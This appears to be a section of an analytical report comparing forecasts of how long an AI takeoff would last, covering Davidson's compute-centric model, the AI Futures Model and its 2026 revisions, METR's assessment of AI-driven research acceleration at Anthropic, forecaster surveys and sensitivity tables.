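The 19-year figure and the range of three to twenty years measure different quantities, so it means nothing that one falls inside the other. The range is an estimate of how long an actual effort would take, in which people may use machines, buy more chips and improve their methods as they go. The 19 years describe a hypothetical case in which people don't use the best automated researcher they have built. Forecasters need that figure only to divide it by a multiplier.

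The 19 years also start much later than a human-led effort, which begins with people and their tools. They start with an AI that already matches the best human researchers and end with one that is vastly better at AI research. A company with superhuman AI researchers would already far outperform today's best research groups in one field, so the human-led effort could be nearly over when the 19 years begin.

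The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is a closer match to a human-led effort, because in the forecast's main case elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents throughout it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this step to take about four months with the agents' help. That is far less than three years, but the forecast assumes the laboratory has already made the substantial progress needed to build superhuman coders.

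### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model doesn't use human-only years. It treats takeoff as a distance in effective computation, which allows for better algorithms, and simulates how quickly AI developers cover that distance:

1. Estimate how much effective computation it takes to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks. Davidson based this on estimates of the computation in the human brain.
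2. Estimate how much less would be enough for 20% of the tasks. The gap between the two amounts is the distance.
3. Divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and work out what share of them AI can do at its current level.
4. Combine that share with the computing power available for running AI and for experiments, to get the total research effort.
5. Convert the effort into better technology with a growth model in which ideas get harder to find.
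6. Recalculate effective computation and return to the third step, until AI can do every task.

Davidson's illustration of a smooth takeoff uses a steady continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year, at which a ten-thousandfold gap would take a little over eight years to cross. Crossing it in three years would need an average rate of about 3.1, and the extra growth has to come from rising investment and the automation of research.

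The model's median estimate was about three years from 20% of tasks to all of them, with about a 15% chance of less than one year and about a 60% chance of less than five. On these figures, takeoff would most likely last several years, but there is a significant chance of a fast one.

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings originally put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This changes the expected arrival date of AGI but provides little evidence about whether three years was a good estimate of the takeoff's length.

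Davidson also did not design the model to describe progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Epoch AI's GATE, which extends the model to study automation across the economy, has the same limit. In GATE, software research depends on investment, so better software does not directly lead to more research, and takeoffs are less extreme. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered GATE's cap far too low.

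Davidson and Houlden's 2025 work for Forethought covers the period that the older model left out, and estimates how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year once AI does all the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that an early version gave a 50% chance of at least three years' progress in one year. The published version raised this to about 60%, and gave about a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year. These figures count total progress at recent rates, and roughly half of that progress has come from larger training runs. If better software had to supply all of it, fitting three years' progress into one would require software to improve about six times as fast as usual.

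### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model simulates the path from today's systems to superintelligence, including growth in computing power, which the old forecast had held fixed. It tracks how well AI can program and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

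Two new milestones matter for comparing the results. An automated coder can replace a project's whole programming staff, but it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the people it replaces. It is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so a takeoff measured from it will tend to look longer. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is well short of superintelligence.

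Whether the final acceleration takes months or many years depends largely on how long each doubling of the speedup from AI takes compared with the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each took about 0.7 times as long. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste were improving. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.7^5) / 0.3 ≈ 17 months at a ratio of 0.7, and

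6 × (1.2^5 − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 45 months at a ratio of 1.2.

With Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. Growing computing power and better programming also speed up progress, so takeoff can still be short even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of less than three years. His own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, and a year or more might be long enough for this to matter.

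Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked on the old forecast, called it the best model of its kind but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. In the model, takeoffs that start sooner tend to be faster, because the same settings strengthen automation before and after the start. He wasn't sure this was right, because a later start would also mean a larger hardware surplus, which could make takeoff faster. He expected little evidence on takeoff during 2026 and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values.

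### The 2026 updates

Most of the changes to forecasts in early 2026 were to when takeoff would start. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also became about a year and a half earlier. The time between the two milestones therefore hardly changed, although small revisions made Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff slightly faster.

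In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to the forecasting model the time a laboratory needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Earlier documents had not made clear whether the forecasts allowed for regulation and voluntary restraint, and some of them had assumed that they did while others had assumed that they did not. From then on, every forecast described what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so a pause like those of 2026 would not show that such a forecast was wrong.

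Brendan Halstead's figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show how much of a takeoff forecast can come from assumptions outside the model. His takeoff runs from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. To allow for AI that automates chip production, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Half of the simulations therefore had to finish within five years, and a quarter within two, whatever the model implied. To allow for unknown slow steps, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months. Both corrections are reasonable, but the round numbers are guesses.

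The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to figures from the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the 0.9 increase. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

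All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, and they give chances of 35% to 65% that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If both systems arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them, so these odds make a fast takeoff from the first to the second about as likely as not.

The evidence for this is thin in places. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other causes. Lifland and colleagues reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027, but they came from the far tail of a model that the new data had contradicted. The group could not say with confidence why the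 model had failed, and if the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may be wrong too. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends without modeling automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although several of the trends come from the same company over the same short period. *Quickly, There's No Time* accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also warns that small errors about how fast progress is accelerating cause large errors in the dates.

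METR's figure is also relevant to the estimate of three to twenty years, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. If the estimate assumes no AI help, a constant 1.7-fold speedup would shorten it to between 21 months and 12 years. If the estimate already allows for AI help, it includes some or all of the speedup, and dividing by 1.7 would count that part twice.

### Forecasters' answers and the models

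Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch how long two steps of the takeoff would take. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with a range from zero to 2.1 years. Three forecast the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, and gave one year, with a range from 0.1 to 2.1 years.

For that step, the forecasters expected only 11.5 human-only years of work, compared with 19 in the main forecast, but more than three times as much calendar time. Dividing the human-only years by the calendar years gives an average multiplier of about 12 for these forecasters and about 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Three people are too few to settle which is closer to the truth, but the difference shows that the disagreement was mostly about how much AI researchers would speed up the work. The forecasts also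 date from early 2025, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its views.

The main forecasts of length differ in where they start and stop:

| Forecast | Start | End | Predicted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median about 3 years; 15% under 1 year, 60% under 5 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
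| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI does all AI research | Three more years of ordinary progress | About 60% under 1 year |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |

Davidson's 60% for five years and Lifland's 60% for three are closer than they look. Davidson probably starts counting earlier, since AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work may still be unable to replace a programming staff. But he also stops earlier, when AI can do everything people can, while Lifland counts until superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is for a different event, a fixed amount of progress that need not reach superintelligence.

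The reliability of any such figure depends on how well anyone knows the inputs. The table starts with the step that would take humans alone 19 years, uses a multiplier of 25, and changes each input by a factor of three. In the last column, the multiplier rises tenfold during the step, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed.

| Human-only years | Multiplier at the start | Time if the multiplier stays constant | Time if it rises tenfold |
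|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 9 months | 3.6 months |
| 57 | 25 | 27 months | 11 months |
| 6.3 | 25 | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 19 | 75 | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 19 | 8.3 | 27 months | 11 months |
| 57 | 8.3 | nearly 7 years | 2.7 years |
| 6.3 | 75 | 1 month | 12 days |

If the multiplier stays constant, a threefold error in either input is enough to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. If the multiplier rises tenfold, the takeoff becomes slow only if both inputs are wrong in the same direction. Errors that large are easy to make, since estimates of the multiplier alone ranged from 24 to 417 depending on the method.
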